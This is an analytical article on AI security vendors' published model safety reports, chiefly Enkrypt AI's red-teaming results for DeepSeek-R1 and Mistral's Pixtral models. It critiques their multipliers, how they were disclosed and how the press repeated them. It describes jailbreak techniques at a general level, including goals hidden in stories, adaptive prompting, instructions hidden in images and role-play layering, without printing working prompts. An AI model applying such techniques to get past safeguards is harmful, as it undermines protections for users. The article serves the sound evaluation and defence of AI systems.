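# AI security vendors' own model safety reports: the dispute over Enkrypt AI and similar firms

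## What Enkrypt AI published and what the dispute is about

AI security vendors sell tools for testing, filtering and monitoring AI systems. Many also test other companies' models and publish the results. These reports tend to lead with a comparison, such as a claim that one model is "11 times more likely" than another to produce harmful output, and news outlets repeat the figures. The vendors also sell products meant to fix the weaknesses they describe, which is one reason people disagree about how far to trust the numbers.

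The Boston company Enkrypt AI published two widely reported model safety reports in 2025. The January report covered DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the May report covered Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B, two models from the French company Mistral AI that accept images as well as text. Other vendors do similar work. In February 2025 the security company CalypsoAI started ranking a dozen popular models, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 96.25 points while OpenAI's GPT-4o came fourth with 75.06. In July 2026 the firm Mindgard gave Axios an exclusive on a jailbreak, a way of wording or presenting a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) described a simple prompt that got past the image safeguards of the chatbot Grok.

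### Enkrypt AI and its products

Researchers with Yale doctorates founded Enkrypt AI in 2022, and one of them, Sahil Agarwal, is its chief executive. According to the announcements in Enkrypt AI's *Newsroom*, the company raised $2.35 million in seed funding in February 2024 and that September joined a start-up programme run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

Much of what the company sells builds on red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses. Enkrypt's software automates this by sending a model large numbers of hostile prompts and adapting them as it goes. The company also sells guardrails (filters that block harmful requests or answers), monitoring dashboards, and a tool that checks AI applications against regulations. Enkrypt AI's *Comprehensive AI Security Platform* is listed on Amazon's software marketplace at $25,000 for a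 one-year enterprise contract, with extra charges for heavy use.

In August 2026 Anaconda, a software firm best known for distributing packages for the Python programming language, announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI and that existing products, plans and support would continue unchanged (Anaconda, 2026). By then Enkrypt had moved towards securing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling other software, and it was still producing large figures. Anaconda reported that Enkrypt had scanned 25,000 of the servers that connect agents to outside tools and had found vulnerabilities in 73% of them. It also described Enkrypt as a compliance partner of OpenAI, whose models are used for comparison in both of the 2025 reports. Anaconda did not say when that partnership began, so it may well have started after the reports were published.

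### How a red-teaming test becomes a number

A tester sends a set of attack prompts to a model and collects the answers. A judge, either a person or a program, then decides whether each attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks the judge counts as successful. Dividing a model's ASR by that of a comparison model gives a multiplier.

Suppose a tester sends the same 200 prompts to two models, and the judge counts 60 harmful answers from model A and 6 from model B. The attack success rates are 30% and 3%, which gives a multiplier of 10. Model A is "10 times more likely to produce harmful output" than model B, on those prompts and according to that judge. The multiplier would also be 10 if the counts were 10 and 1, but model A would then have resisted 95% of the attacks instead of 70%.

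Enkrypt also uses success rates to build a public ranking, its LLM Safety Leaderboard. The ranking covered 36 models when it began in May 2024, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo had the best overall risk score, 15.23, even though it failed more than a third of the bias tests. That score is the plain average of four figures that MediaPost printed: 0.00% for jailbreaks, 38.27% for bias, 21.78% for malicious code and 0.86% for toxic language.

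The current version averages scores in five categories: bias, harmful content, toxicity, insecure code, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Enkrypt AI calls the result a "NIST Risk Score", after risk categories from the US standards agency NIST, but calculates it itself. Each category has equal weight, so a percentage point of profanity counts as much as a percentage point of weapons information.

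### The headline claims

Enkrypt published its R1 findings on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released the model. R1's low cost had shaken technology shares that week, and interest in anything about DeepSeek was intense. In the press release Enkrypt AI (2025) compared R1 with three American models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The Pixtral report followed on 8 May, with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as comparison models. The main claims are these:

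| Tested model | Category | Multiplier | Comparison model | Tested model's own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmful output | 11 | o1 | 45% of tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Insecure code | 4 | o1 | 78% of tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Toxicity | 4 | GPT-4o | 6.68% of responses |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CBRN information | 3.5 | o1 and Claude 3 Opus | No rate in the press release |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bias | 3 | Claude 3 Opus | 83% of tests |
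| Pixtral models | Child sexual exploitation text | 60 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% of all prompts, on average |
| Pixtral models | CBRN information | 18 to 40 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% of attacks |

"Harmful output" in the R1 tests includes guides to planning crimes, information on illegal weapons and extremist propaganda. "Toxicity" means profanity, hate speech and extremist language. The bias tests asked the model to connect qualities, emotions or professions with groups defined by race, religion, gender or health. The multipliers are a poor guide to how often each of these very different failures occurred. R1's smallest multiplier, 3 for bias, belongs to the category with the highest success rate.

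Successful attacks also differ in how dangerous they are. Enkrypt AI's example of a CBRN failure was R1's detailed explanation of how mustard gas interacts with DNA. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* added that scientists have studied and understood those interactions for years.

To test Pixtral, Enkrypt turned 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about CBRN weapons into pairs of images and text. The models replied only in text. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) attributed the failures to instructions hidden in the image files, which could get past a filter that checks only the written request.

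The two ends of the range "18 to 40 times" come from different parts of Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025), so the range is not a margin of uncertainty. The findings section gives a CBRN multiplier of 18 for Pixtral-Large, while the summary at the front gives 40 for both Pixtral models. The figure of 60 applies to Pixtral-Large alone in the findings section but to both models in the summary.

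### From press release to headline

Enkrypt AI's claims about R1 lost detail in its own press release, before journalists reported them. On the web page for Enkrypt's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), the bias section reports that R1 was three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus and about as biased as GPT-4o and o1. The press release included only the comparison with Claude 3 Opus. Its headline described R1 as "11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content" and credited "Security Research", without naming o1 or Enkrypt. Only the text below the headline explained what the 11 referred to.

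Enkrypt AI's *Newsroom* lists five news stories about DeepSeek dated the same day as the release, including pieces in Axios, Euronews and Infosecurity. Three days later, Computer Weekly published a fairly careful account. It called the findings "preliminary evidence", wrote that Enkrypt's researchers "claimed" the multipliers, and named the comparison model for each one.

Two days later, TechRadar published *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. Enkrypt's figure compared how often R1 and one other model, o1, gave harmful answers under deliberate attack. TechRadar's headline turned this into a comparison of danger with "other AI chatbots", and its opening sentence turned it into the likelihood that cybercriminals would exploit the model, which Enkrypt had not measured. TechRadar also wrote that 45% of the tests conducted had got past R1's safety protocols,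 but in the press release the 45% applies only to the harmful-content tests.

The swap from o1 to "other chatbots" matters most because, in Enkrypt's own data, the choice of comparison model can greatly change a result. On bias, R1 looks three times worse than Claude 3 Opus but no worse than two other American models, so the claim "three times more biased than other chatbots" would contradict the report. The 11-fold figure for harmful output compares R1 only with o1 and doesn't support a claim about chatbots in general. Calling R1 "dangerous" would also require a different kind of evidence, such as how useful the harmful answers were to someone who meant to act on them.

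The press reported the Pixtral figures more or less intact, but with a somewhat narrower focus. Enkrypt AI wrote in its press release that such risks could appear in any multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) and that it had tested several. Its co-founder Prashanth also wrote that the risks were not unique to Mistral, in an article that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished. The Euronews headline, however, compared Mistral only with OpenAI.

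### What Mistral, Thorn and AWS said

Pascale Davies's Euronews article, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, has the fullest record of the reactions. A Mistral spokesperson told Euronews that the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. Mistral neither disputed nor accepted the 60-times figure in that statement. The spokesperson called red teaming for this kind of material essential and said that Mistral was partnering on it with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse.

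Thorn's spokesperson gave Davies a different account, saying that Thorn was not working with Mistral on any red teaming at the time, although the two were in discussions. Mistral had already signed up to a set of child-safety principles that Thorn organised, covering how companies develop, deploy and maintain generative models, and had promised to publish its progress. Thorn included Mistral in its progress report for April 2024 to April 2025. Those commitments are not the same as the joint testing that Mistral's statement implied.

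AWS had a stake in the matter because Enkrypt tested Mistral's Pixtral-Large through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models. AWS also sold Enkrypt's software on its marketplace, so it had business ties to both companies. There is little evidence of how it reacted. ITEdgeNews, an African technology site, paraphrased AWS in one line as emphasising collaboration on safety measures to protect users, which is not a response to the findings. The line may have come from Enkrypt's side, because the same item contains the phrase "we think your readers will want to know", which reads like a publicist's email to an editor.

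### The two sides of the dispute

Most published criticism is of vendor research or of red teaming in general, and it seldom names Enkrypt. Much of it concerns commercial interest, since a company that sells guardrails gains when customers believe that models are unsafe without them. Critics also object that vendors don't publish their prompts and judging rules, so nobody else can repeat the tests, and that they release results through press offices without peer review. A more technical objection is that the multipliers, which compare one model's failure rate with another's, become unstable when the comparison model rarely fails.

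Enkrypt's own publications give these general complaints some basis. The company calls its leaderboard "independent" on its website, but MediaPost reported that the analysis behind it relied on proprietary research. In the marketplace listing, the company tells buyers that red teaming is "ineffective" without guardrails to remove the threats it finds, and Enkrypt sells both. Agarwal's answer, according to MediaPost, is that the aim is to give people accurate information about risks and how to solve them, not to scare them.

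The main argument for vendor reports is coverage. Vendors test models that nobody else has tested in public, and they do it soon after release, when businesses are deciding whether to adopt them. Enkrypt AI now advertises rankings of more than 200 models. The safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four for the launch of its own ranking, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But FAR.AI was trying to estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably, which is more demanding and hard to extend to hundreds of models.

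This defence suits the less famous models on Enkrypt's list better than R1. Several groups examined R1 within days of its release, and Computer Weekly noted that Enkrypt's results agreed with tests by Palo Alto Networks, which had also used jailbreaks to get weapon-making instructions out of the model. That agreement makes it more credible that R1's safeguards were weak, although Palo Alto Networks is also a security vendor. The agreement doesn't support the figure of 11, which depends just as much on how o1 performed.

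## What the reports disclose and what their publisher stands to gain

Enkrypt's full reports contain more detail than its press releases, but not enough for anyone outside the company to repeat the tests. The R1 report is less detailed than the Pixtral report, which supplies some missing basics, such as how many prompts Enkrypt used.

### How Enkrypt tested R1

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) briefly describes its method for each of its five categories. For harmful content, the testers hid a forbidden goal inside a story and also used an attack that adjusts its prompt in response to the model's answers. For toxicity, they gave R1 partial sentences to complete. For "insecure code", they asked for malicious software in several programming languages. That last label is misleading because programmers normally use it to mean ordinary code with exploitable mistakes. A business that reads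 about a 78% rate of insecure code could easily conclude that R1 often makes such mistakes, when Enkrypt had tested whether it would write malware.

Enkrypt also uses the CBRN label loosely. It defines the category as chemical, biological and cybersecurity content, and its description of the R1 test mentions no radiological or nuclear questions. R1 gave the unwanted information in 13% of the attacks in this category, the rate missing from the press release.

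Enkrypt doesn't state how many prompts it used, who or what judged the answers, or how many attempts each attack got. The number of attempts matters a lot when an attack adapts, because a model that refuses for three rounds may comply in the tenth. Enkrypt also leaves out the model settings, the margins of error, and whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service or ran it elsewhere.

The missing prompt count alone makes the percentages hard to interpret. A success rate of 45% could mean 9 successes in 20 tests or 450 in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66% with 20 tests, and from 42% to 48% with 1,000. The toxicity rate is 6.68%, and no fraction with a denominator below 374 rounds to that figure, so Enkrypt probably collected at least 374 answers in this category, unless it averaged several rates. The other four rates are whole percentages and could come from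 very small tests.

Enkrypt AI rated R1's risk as "HIGH" in all five categories, although the success rates range from 6.68% to 83%. It justifies the toxicity rating by saying that R1 ranked in the bottom fifth of the company's leaderboard, but gives no thresholds for the other ratings. On its web page for the report, Enkrypt also lists R1 as "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, one of NIST's risk categories for generative AI, but describes no environmental test.

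### What the Pixtral report adds

Enkrypt AI disclosed more about its Pixtral tests three months later. It gave the sizes of the two prompt sets, described the subcategories in each, and named the services through which it accessed the two models. It also had people review the responses, and in the exploitation tests they looked for "implicit compliance, suggestive language, or failure to disengage". This standard may well be right for a subject where most people would want a flat refusal, but it doesn't measure practical help, since an answer could fail without containing anything useful to an abuser.

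The report doesn't include the prompt set, the number of reviewers or how often they agreed. Enkrypt had good reason to keep the prompts private, because publishing a tested collection of attacks on these subjects would be dangerous. But it could have safely published the rate of reviewer agreement and the model settings.

Enkrypt also seems to have reused text without checking that it still applied. The Pixtral report repeats the R1 report's definition of CBRN, which includes cybersecurity, although the Pixtral prompts covered only chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science. It also concludes that the models are highly vulnerable to producing "toxic" output, although toxicity wasn't among the listed tests.

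### Do the printed examples show harm?

Enkrypt AI published one example from each category of the R1 tests, and most of them are mild. The question about mustard gas and DNA, which Computer Weekly had already queried, isn't about how to make, obtain or spread the gas.

The "insecure code" prompt asks for a program that will "terminate and stay resident", which means it stays in memory after it finishes so that the user can call it up again. Many harmless utilities for DOS, the operating system of early PCs, worked this way, and so did some viruses. R1's answer is a bare skeleton that uses a documented DOS function and does nothing malicious. The printed answer contains the phrase "the formatted version of your text", which suggests that Enkrypt printed a version somebody had tidied up with a chatbot, rather than R1's exact output.

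In the harmful content example, R1 was asked for a blog post on persuasion in terrorist recruitment and wrote one about understanding and countering the tactics. In the toxicity example, all the swearing is in a line that Enkrypt supplied and R1 repeated.

The bias example is more convincing. Enkrypt asked R1 to invent profiles for two job applicants, Kristen Baker and Maria Rodriguez, and to match them to an executive post and a menial one. R1 gave Baker an MBA and the executive post, and Rodriguez a high-school diploma and the menial one. But a model that assigned the posts at random would produce this pairing half the time. Enkrypt would have to repeat the test many times with different names to show a pattern, and it doesn't say whether it did.

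*What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "instruction compliance", where the model did what the request asked, from "harmful consequence", where its output could cause harm. R1's DOS and mustard gas answers are clear cases of compliance but weak evidence of harmful consequence.

Judges differ in how they weigh the two. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges of commonly used types to the same set of answers. For one attack on Meta's Llama 3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another. The second judge had flagged many refusals as harmful, mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. A human annotator, the study's first author, put the rate at 5.0%. Enkrypt says nothing about its judge for R1, although the choice of judge can change a result fourfold.

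Five examples can't show what the whole R1 test set was like. Enkrypt AI may have picked tame ones to avoid printing dangerous material, and the Pixtral report gives some support to that explanation. Its two examples concern a nerve agent and the grooming of a child, and neither request can be read innocently, as the DOS program request can. Enkrypt AI blacked out most of the models' answers, which was responsible but prevents readers from judging whether the answers were accurate or useful.

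### What Enkrypt gains from the results

Both reports end with nearly identical checklists, which recommend safety training based on red-teaming data, continuous automated red teaming, guardrails, monitoring, and "risk cards" that summarise a model's weaknesses. Enkrypt sells red teaming, guardrails and monitoring, and offers the safety training as a service. The Pixtral checklist still includes a recommendation about bias in consumer banking, although Enkrypt hadn't tested the Pixtral models for bias.

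The checklist is also one-sided about guardrails, describing them as "enhancing user satisfaction and engagement". But *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) proposes that, as a general rule, any attempt to reduce the remaining risk makes a system less useful or harder to use. For example, filters can block legitimate medical or legal discussions that share words with harmful ones.

On the day it announced the R1 findings, Enkrypt AI (2025) released its own "safety aligned" version of a DeepSeek model. It reported that extra training had cut the model's overall risk by 47%, recommended pairing the model with Enkrypt's guardrails, and invited other developers to get in touch. The model was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a far smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's output. Enkrypt nevertheless wrote that the work had raised "DeepSeek R1" from 69th to 12th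 place on its leaderboard.

The 47% improvement is hard to interpret because Enkrypt found the weaknesses, generated training data aimed at them, and then measured the result with its own test. The improvement may be smaller against attacks from other sources. Enkrypt put the retrained model online for free, so anyone can test it.

Model developers are potential customers as well as the subjects of these reports. Enkrypt AI has described using its test results to retrain a version of Jamba 1.5, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Enkrypt AI's *Turn pre-release red teaming into a release gate and a training signal* offers testing to safety teams at leading AI companies, with private reporting and "No public disclosure without explicit agreement". Confidentiality is normal in paid security work, but it means that a developer who pays can keep bad results private, while one who doesn't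 may see them reported in the press.

Enkrypt's incentive is a reason to check its numbers, but it doesn't prove they are biased. Proof would require more evidence, such as evidence that Enkrypt dropped tests with unhelpful results, or that independent testers got much lower rates from the same prompts. Outsiders can't look for either without the prompts and full results. They can see that Enkrypt chose what to emphasise, as with the bias comparison in its press release.

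Large multipliers can also work against Enkrypt's interests. Enkrypt sells guardrails, so it benefits when customers believe every model is unsafe. A claim that R1 is 11 times worse than o1 makes o1 look fairly safe, and some of OpenAI's customers might conclude they don't need a separate filter.

### How the disclosure compares with other reports

Evaluators across the field rarely declare conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for the background readers need to interpret an AI evaluation. The form covers six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for review and communication. Integrity includes how the auditors were selected and paid, and any conflicts of interest.

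The researchers scored 20 existing reports on each feature, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. Integrity had the lowest average, 0.15. Three reports scored 1. The other 17 scored 0, including all three from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), two of which it wrote with its American counterpart. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so an auditor who disclosed having no outside review and justified it would get full marks for that item.

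The table shows how Enkrypt's reports score on the six features. I scored the two Enkrypt columns myself, and another scorer might differ by a point on some features. The other two columns come from Staufer and colleagues, except for the averages in the bottom row, which I calculated.

| Feature | Enkrypt on R1 | Enkrypt on Pixtral | DeepSeek on R1 | Average of 20 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
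| What they evaluated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Average of the six | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Enkrypt scores 0 on the first feature because it describes the company but not the testers or their expertise. It gets a point for access in the Pixtral report because it names the services it used, and a point for communication in both reports because it provides a summary and contact details. It scores 0 on integrity in both reports because it doesn't declare its commercial interest as a conflict or say who paid for the tests, though readers can infer that interest from the description of its products.

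### The case for vendor reports

Enkrypt disclosed less than the average report in the study but more than DeepSeek did about its own model. Staufer and colleagues scored reports on nine items, including three general principles such as admitting limitations. DeepSeek's R1 report averaged 0.22 out of 2, as did a Mistral report from October 2023, well before Pixtral. A business that distrusted Enkrypt and turned to the developers instead would have found even less about how the models had been tested.

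Vague definitions of harm are common in academic work too. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own.

Some findings also need no statistics. If a model gives usable advice on a chemical weapon even once, its safeguards can fail in that way, whatever the sample size and however other models behave. Enkrypt AI printed the text of the attack in its Pixtral examples, so Mistral could check them with a few requests. This defence works only for genuine failures, though, and the DOS program isn't one. A single example also shows only that a failure can happen, not how often it does.

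A red team's failure to break a model is weaker evidence that the model is safe than a success is that it is vulnerable, because the team may have used the wrong tools. *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank that tests its own security. Lockpicks help a tester get through a door, but they are a liability for one trying to talk their way past the staff.

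The vendors' speed counts in their favour as well, since a peer-reviewed study of R1 could have taken months.

Security teams have also long used research from companies with something to sell. Antivirus and firewall companies produce much of the public research on malware, and their customers learn to discount the sales pitch. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* defends related reports in which AI developers such as Anthropic describe how attackers misuse their models. Forrester accepts that these reports are marketing but argues that security teams who dismiss them miss valuable information.

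That argument is weaker for Enkrypt's reports. Only Anthropic can see how criminals use its models, so outsiders must rely on its account or go without one. Anyone can download and test R1, an open-weight model, so readers have less reason to accept a report that omits its methods.

### Fuller methods in Enkrypt's research papers

Enkrypt's researchers described their methods in more detail in *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on seven models through images and sound. They broke down their 1,900 prompts by category and type of input, named their judge (OpenAI's GPT-4.1), gave the formula for the success rate and discussed limitations. They also notified the developers before publication. However, they didn't test R1 or Pixtral, so the paper doesn't fill the gaps in the two reports.

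Publishing this much detail lets readers catch mistakes by comparing the paper's claims with its methods, which nobody could do with the R1 report. In their discussion, Kumar and colleagues describe Google's Gemini models as resistant to image attacks and Meta's Llama 4 as robust against audio attacks. But according to their methods section, they tested Gemini only with audio and Llama 4 only with images.

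*SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, describes the software that Enkrypt uses to generate test prompts. The paper used GPT-4o as the judge and counted a category of harm as broken if at least one prompt in it worked, which gives higher rates than counting individual prompts. The R1 percentages seem to count individual tests, but Enkrypt doesn't define them. GPT-4o was also one of the comparison models for R1, so if Enkrypt used it as the judge again, GPT-4o scored its own answers as well as R1's.

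In 2024, Kumar and colleagues presented *SAGE-RT* as a poster at a red-teaming workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does. The paper came out before both reports and is about a way of generating prompts, so its acceptance is not evidence for or against the R1 or Pixtral results.

### What OWASP tells buyers to ask for

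In February 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. The guide is meant to help companies that hire red-teaming vendors tell serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings.

According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP wants vendors to provide reproducible results, tests designed for the customer's system, human checks on serious findings, and transparent metrics such as the jailbreak success rate. It warns against vendors that use severity scores they can't explain, promise complete coverage, or present stock jailbreaks as original work.

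Enkrypt's reports meet some of these criteria. They give success rates, and people reviewed the Pixtral answers. But outsiders can't reproduce the results, and the "HIGH" ratings have no stated thresholds. The attack in the Pixtral examples matches FigStep, a technique that Enkrypt's researchers credited to others in *Beyond Text*. The Pixtral report doesn't name FigStep. Using a known attack is sensible, since real attackers would do the same, but a customer would want to know whether they were paying for new research.

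OWASP wrote its criteria for buyers, who can ask for prompts, judging rules and logs before they sign a contract. Journalists and other readers of a free report don't have this leverage, so they depend on what the vendor chooses to publish.

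## Whether the multipliers hold up

### The choice of comparison model

In its full report, Enkrypt AI put R1's 45% success rate at 11 times o1's, 6 times Claude 3 Opus's and 2.5 times GPT-4o's, which implies rates of about 4%, 7.5% and 18% for those models. All three multipliers use the same R1 answers, but Enkrypt's headline on harmful output gave only the largest, the comparison with o1.

The table repeats this calculation for every category. Each cell gives Enkrypt's multiplier, followed by the success rate it implies for the comparison model.

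| Category | R1's rate | Against o1 | Against Claude 3 Opus | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 45% | 11 (4.1%) | 6 (7.5%) | 2.5 (18%) |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 (17%) | 2.5 (31%) | 1.25 (62%) |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 2.5 (2.7%) | None given (almost 0%) | 4.5 (1.5%) |
| CBRN information | 13% | 3.5 (3.7%) | 3.5 (3.7%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| Bias | 83% | "Similar" | 3 (28%) | "Similar" |

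For each category, Enkrypt publicised the largest multiplier it had calculated, though it rounded both 4.5s down to 4. Choosing the largest matters most for code. R1 looks far worse than o1 at refusing to write malware, but GPT-4o wrote malware in roughly 62% of the tests, so a business already using GPT-4o would see little difference after switching to R1.

Comparing R1 with o1 is reasonable because both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But R1 and o1 scored about the same on bias, and for that comparison Enkrypt switched to Claude 3 Opus, which Enkrypt's *Safety Leaderboard* lists as the safest model.

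The comparison model's failure rate also limits how large a multiplier can get. Claude 3 Opus failed about 28% of the bias tests, so even a model that failed all of them would get a multiplier of 3.6. o1 failed about 4% of the harmful output tests, so the maximum there is about 24. This is why bias, R1's most frequent failure, has its smallest multiplier.

The multiplier also depends on whether the tester counts failures or successes. R1 resisted 55% of the harmful-output attacks and o1 resisted about 96%, so o1 was 1.7 times as likely to resist. That is the same result as "11 times more likely to generate harmful content", but it sounds much less dramatic.

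### Multipliers based on a handful of failures

Enkrypt's 60-fold figure for Pixtral-Large comes from 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation. Pixtral-Large can have failed at most 500 times, so if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet faced the same prompts, each failed at most 8 times.

Such small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose Pixtral-Large failed 480 times and GPT-4o failed 8 times. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's failure rate would run from about 0.7% to 3.1%, so the multiplier could be from roughly 30 to 140.

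Each comparison model probably failed fewer than 8 times. Enkrypt AI reported that 68% of all prompts succeeded on average, and 90% of the CBRN attacks. If both figures cover both Pixtral models, between 46% and 59% of the exploitation prompts succeeded, depending on how Enkrypt calculated the average. If the rate was 60%, Pixtral-Large would have failed 300 times and each comparison model 5 times. One more failure by GPT-4o would lower its multiplier to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75.

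The whole gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since even a 30-fold difference is huge. But 500 prompts are too few to support a figure as precise as "60 times".

The same calculation for R1 depends on the number of tests, which Enkrypt didn't publish. If it ran 100 harmful-output tests on each model, o1 failed about 4 of them, and the multiplier of 11 could be from about 4.5 to 41. With 1,000 tests, the range would narrow to 8–15. Both ranges treat R1's 45% as exact, so the true ranges are slightly wider.

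### Two CBRN figures that don't fit together

Enkrypt gave a CBRN multiplier of 18 for Pixtral-Large in one place and 40 for both Pixtral models in another. With the stated attack success rate of 90%, a multiplier of 18 implies that attacks on the comparison models succeeded 5% of the time, or 10 times in 200 prompts. A multiplier of 40 implies 2.25%, or 4 to 5 times. Sampling error can't explain the difference if both figures come from the same set of answers.

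The two multipliers could share a baseline only if Pixtral-Large failed much less than 90% of the time. No model can fail more than 100% of the time, so a multiplier of 40 requires a baseline failure rate of 2.5% or less. At that rate, a multiplier of 18 means that Pixtral-Large failed at most 45% of the time. The 90% would then have to describe Pixtral-12B alone, which contradicts Enkrypt's use of the 40-fold figure for both models.

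The numbers would also be consistent if one multiplier referred to GPT-4o and the other to Claude. But Enkrypt applied both multipliers to both models, so it probably mislabelled or miscalculated at least one multiplier.

Enkrypt's publicity for a later CBRN study of ten models has a similar problem. *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study*, the company's announcement in CIO Influence, gives success rates ranging from 18.9% to 84.3% but lists Claude Opus 4 at 14.3%, below that range.

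### When two success rates are comparable

Even a large, carefully calculated multiplier can mislead if the two rates measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a fair comparison needs. All six authors work at Microsoft, and their examples come from academic research on jailbreaks, but the reasoning also applies to vendor reports.

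They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack, on a certain population of harmful requests, produces the unwanted behaviour. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and the tests measure it accurately. A medical researcher wouldn't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

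Testers can make this mistake by allowing different numbers of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

One jailbreak's developers picked the most harmful of 392 answers for their own method but took a single answer for a rival. They reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for the rival, and concluded that theirs was better. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

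Giving both models more attempts per prompt can also shrink the multiplier. If R1's 45% and o1's 4.1% were success rates for single attempts, ten independent attempts per prompt would raise them to 99.7% and 34%, and the multiplier would fall from 11 to about 3. Enkrypt doesn't say how many attempts it made, so readers can't tell how its multiplier would change with a different number.

The type of attack can matter just as much. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), a study by Enkrypt's own researchers, tested models with direct requests, disguised requests and a jailbreak that hides the request inside layers of role-play. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed 27% of the time with direct requests and 84% with the role-play. Claude Opus 4's failure rate ranged from 2% to 28% across the three attack types, while Mistral Small's stayed between 89% and 96%. Depending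 on the attack type, someone citing the study could therefore report that Mistral Small was about 45 times more likely to fail than Claude, or just over 3 times.

The ranking of models can also change. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026), a Cisco report, found that leading models ranked differently for safety when tested with single messages than with longer conversations.

The prompts also have to ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Such a test counts answers to harmless questions as unsafe, so a model that refuses too much will look safe. The same concern applies to the R1 examples Enkrypt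 printed, such as the DOS program.

### How a judge's mistakes change the multiplier

A judge can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these mistakes affect the result:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of attacks that succeed, and E(ASR) is the success rate the tester measures on average. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge correctly flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuccessful attacks that the judge wrongly flags.

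Suppose two models have true failure rates of 45% and 1%, a 45-fold gap, and the judge correctly flags 90% of failures (its TPR) and wrongly flags 3% of safe responses (its FPR). The weaker model's measured rate is 0.90 × 0.45 + 0.03 × 0.55, or about 42%. The stronger model's is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99, or about 3.9%. The measured gap is only about 11-fold because roughly three quarters of the stronger model's apparent failures are the judge's mistakes.

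These invented numbers happen to produce a result close to Enkrypt's, so its figure of 11 could understate the real difference between R1 and o1. A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models pulls the multiplier towards 1, whereas critics of vendor reports tend to assume that errors exaggerate the danger.

A judge can exaggerate the gap if its error rates differ between the two models. Suppose 20% of R1's answers and 4% of o1's are actually harmful, a 5-fold gap, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from both. If it wrongly flags 30% of R1's harmless answers but only 0.5% of o1's, it will report rates of about 42% and 4%, a 10-fold gap. This could happen if R1 tends to discuss a dangerous subject safely while o1 gives a short refusal, which is easier to judge.

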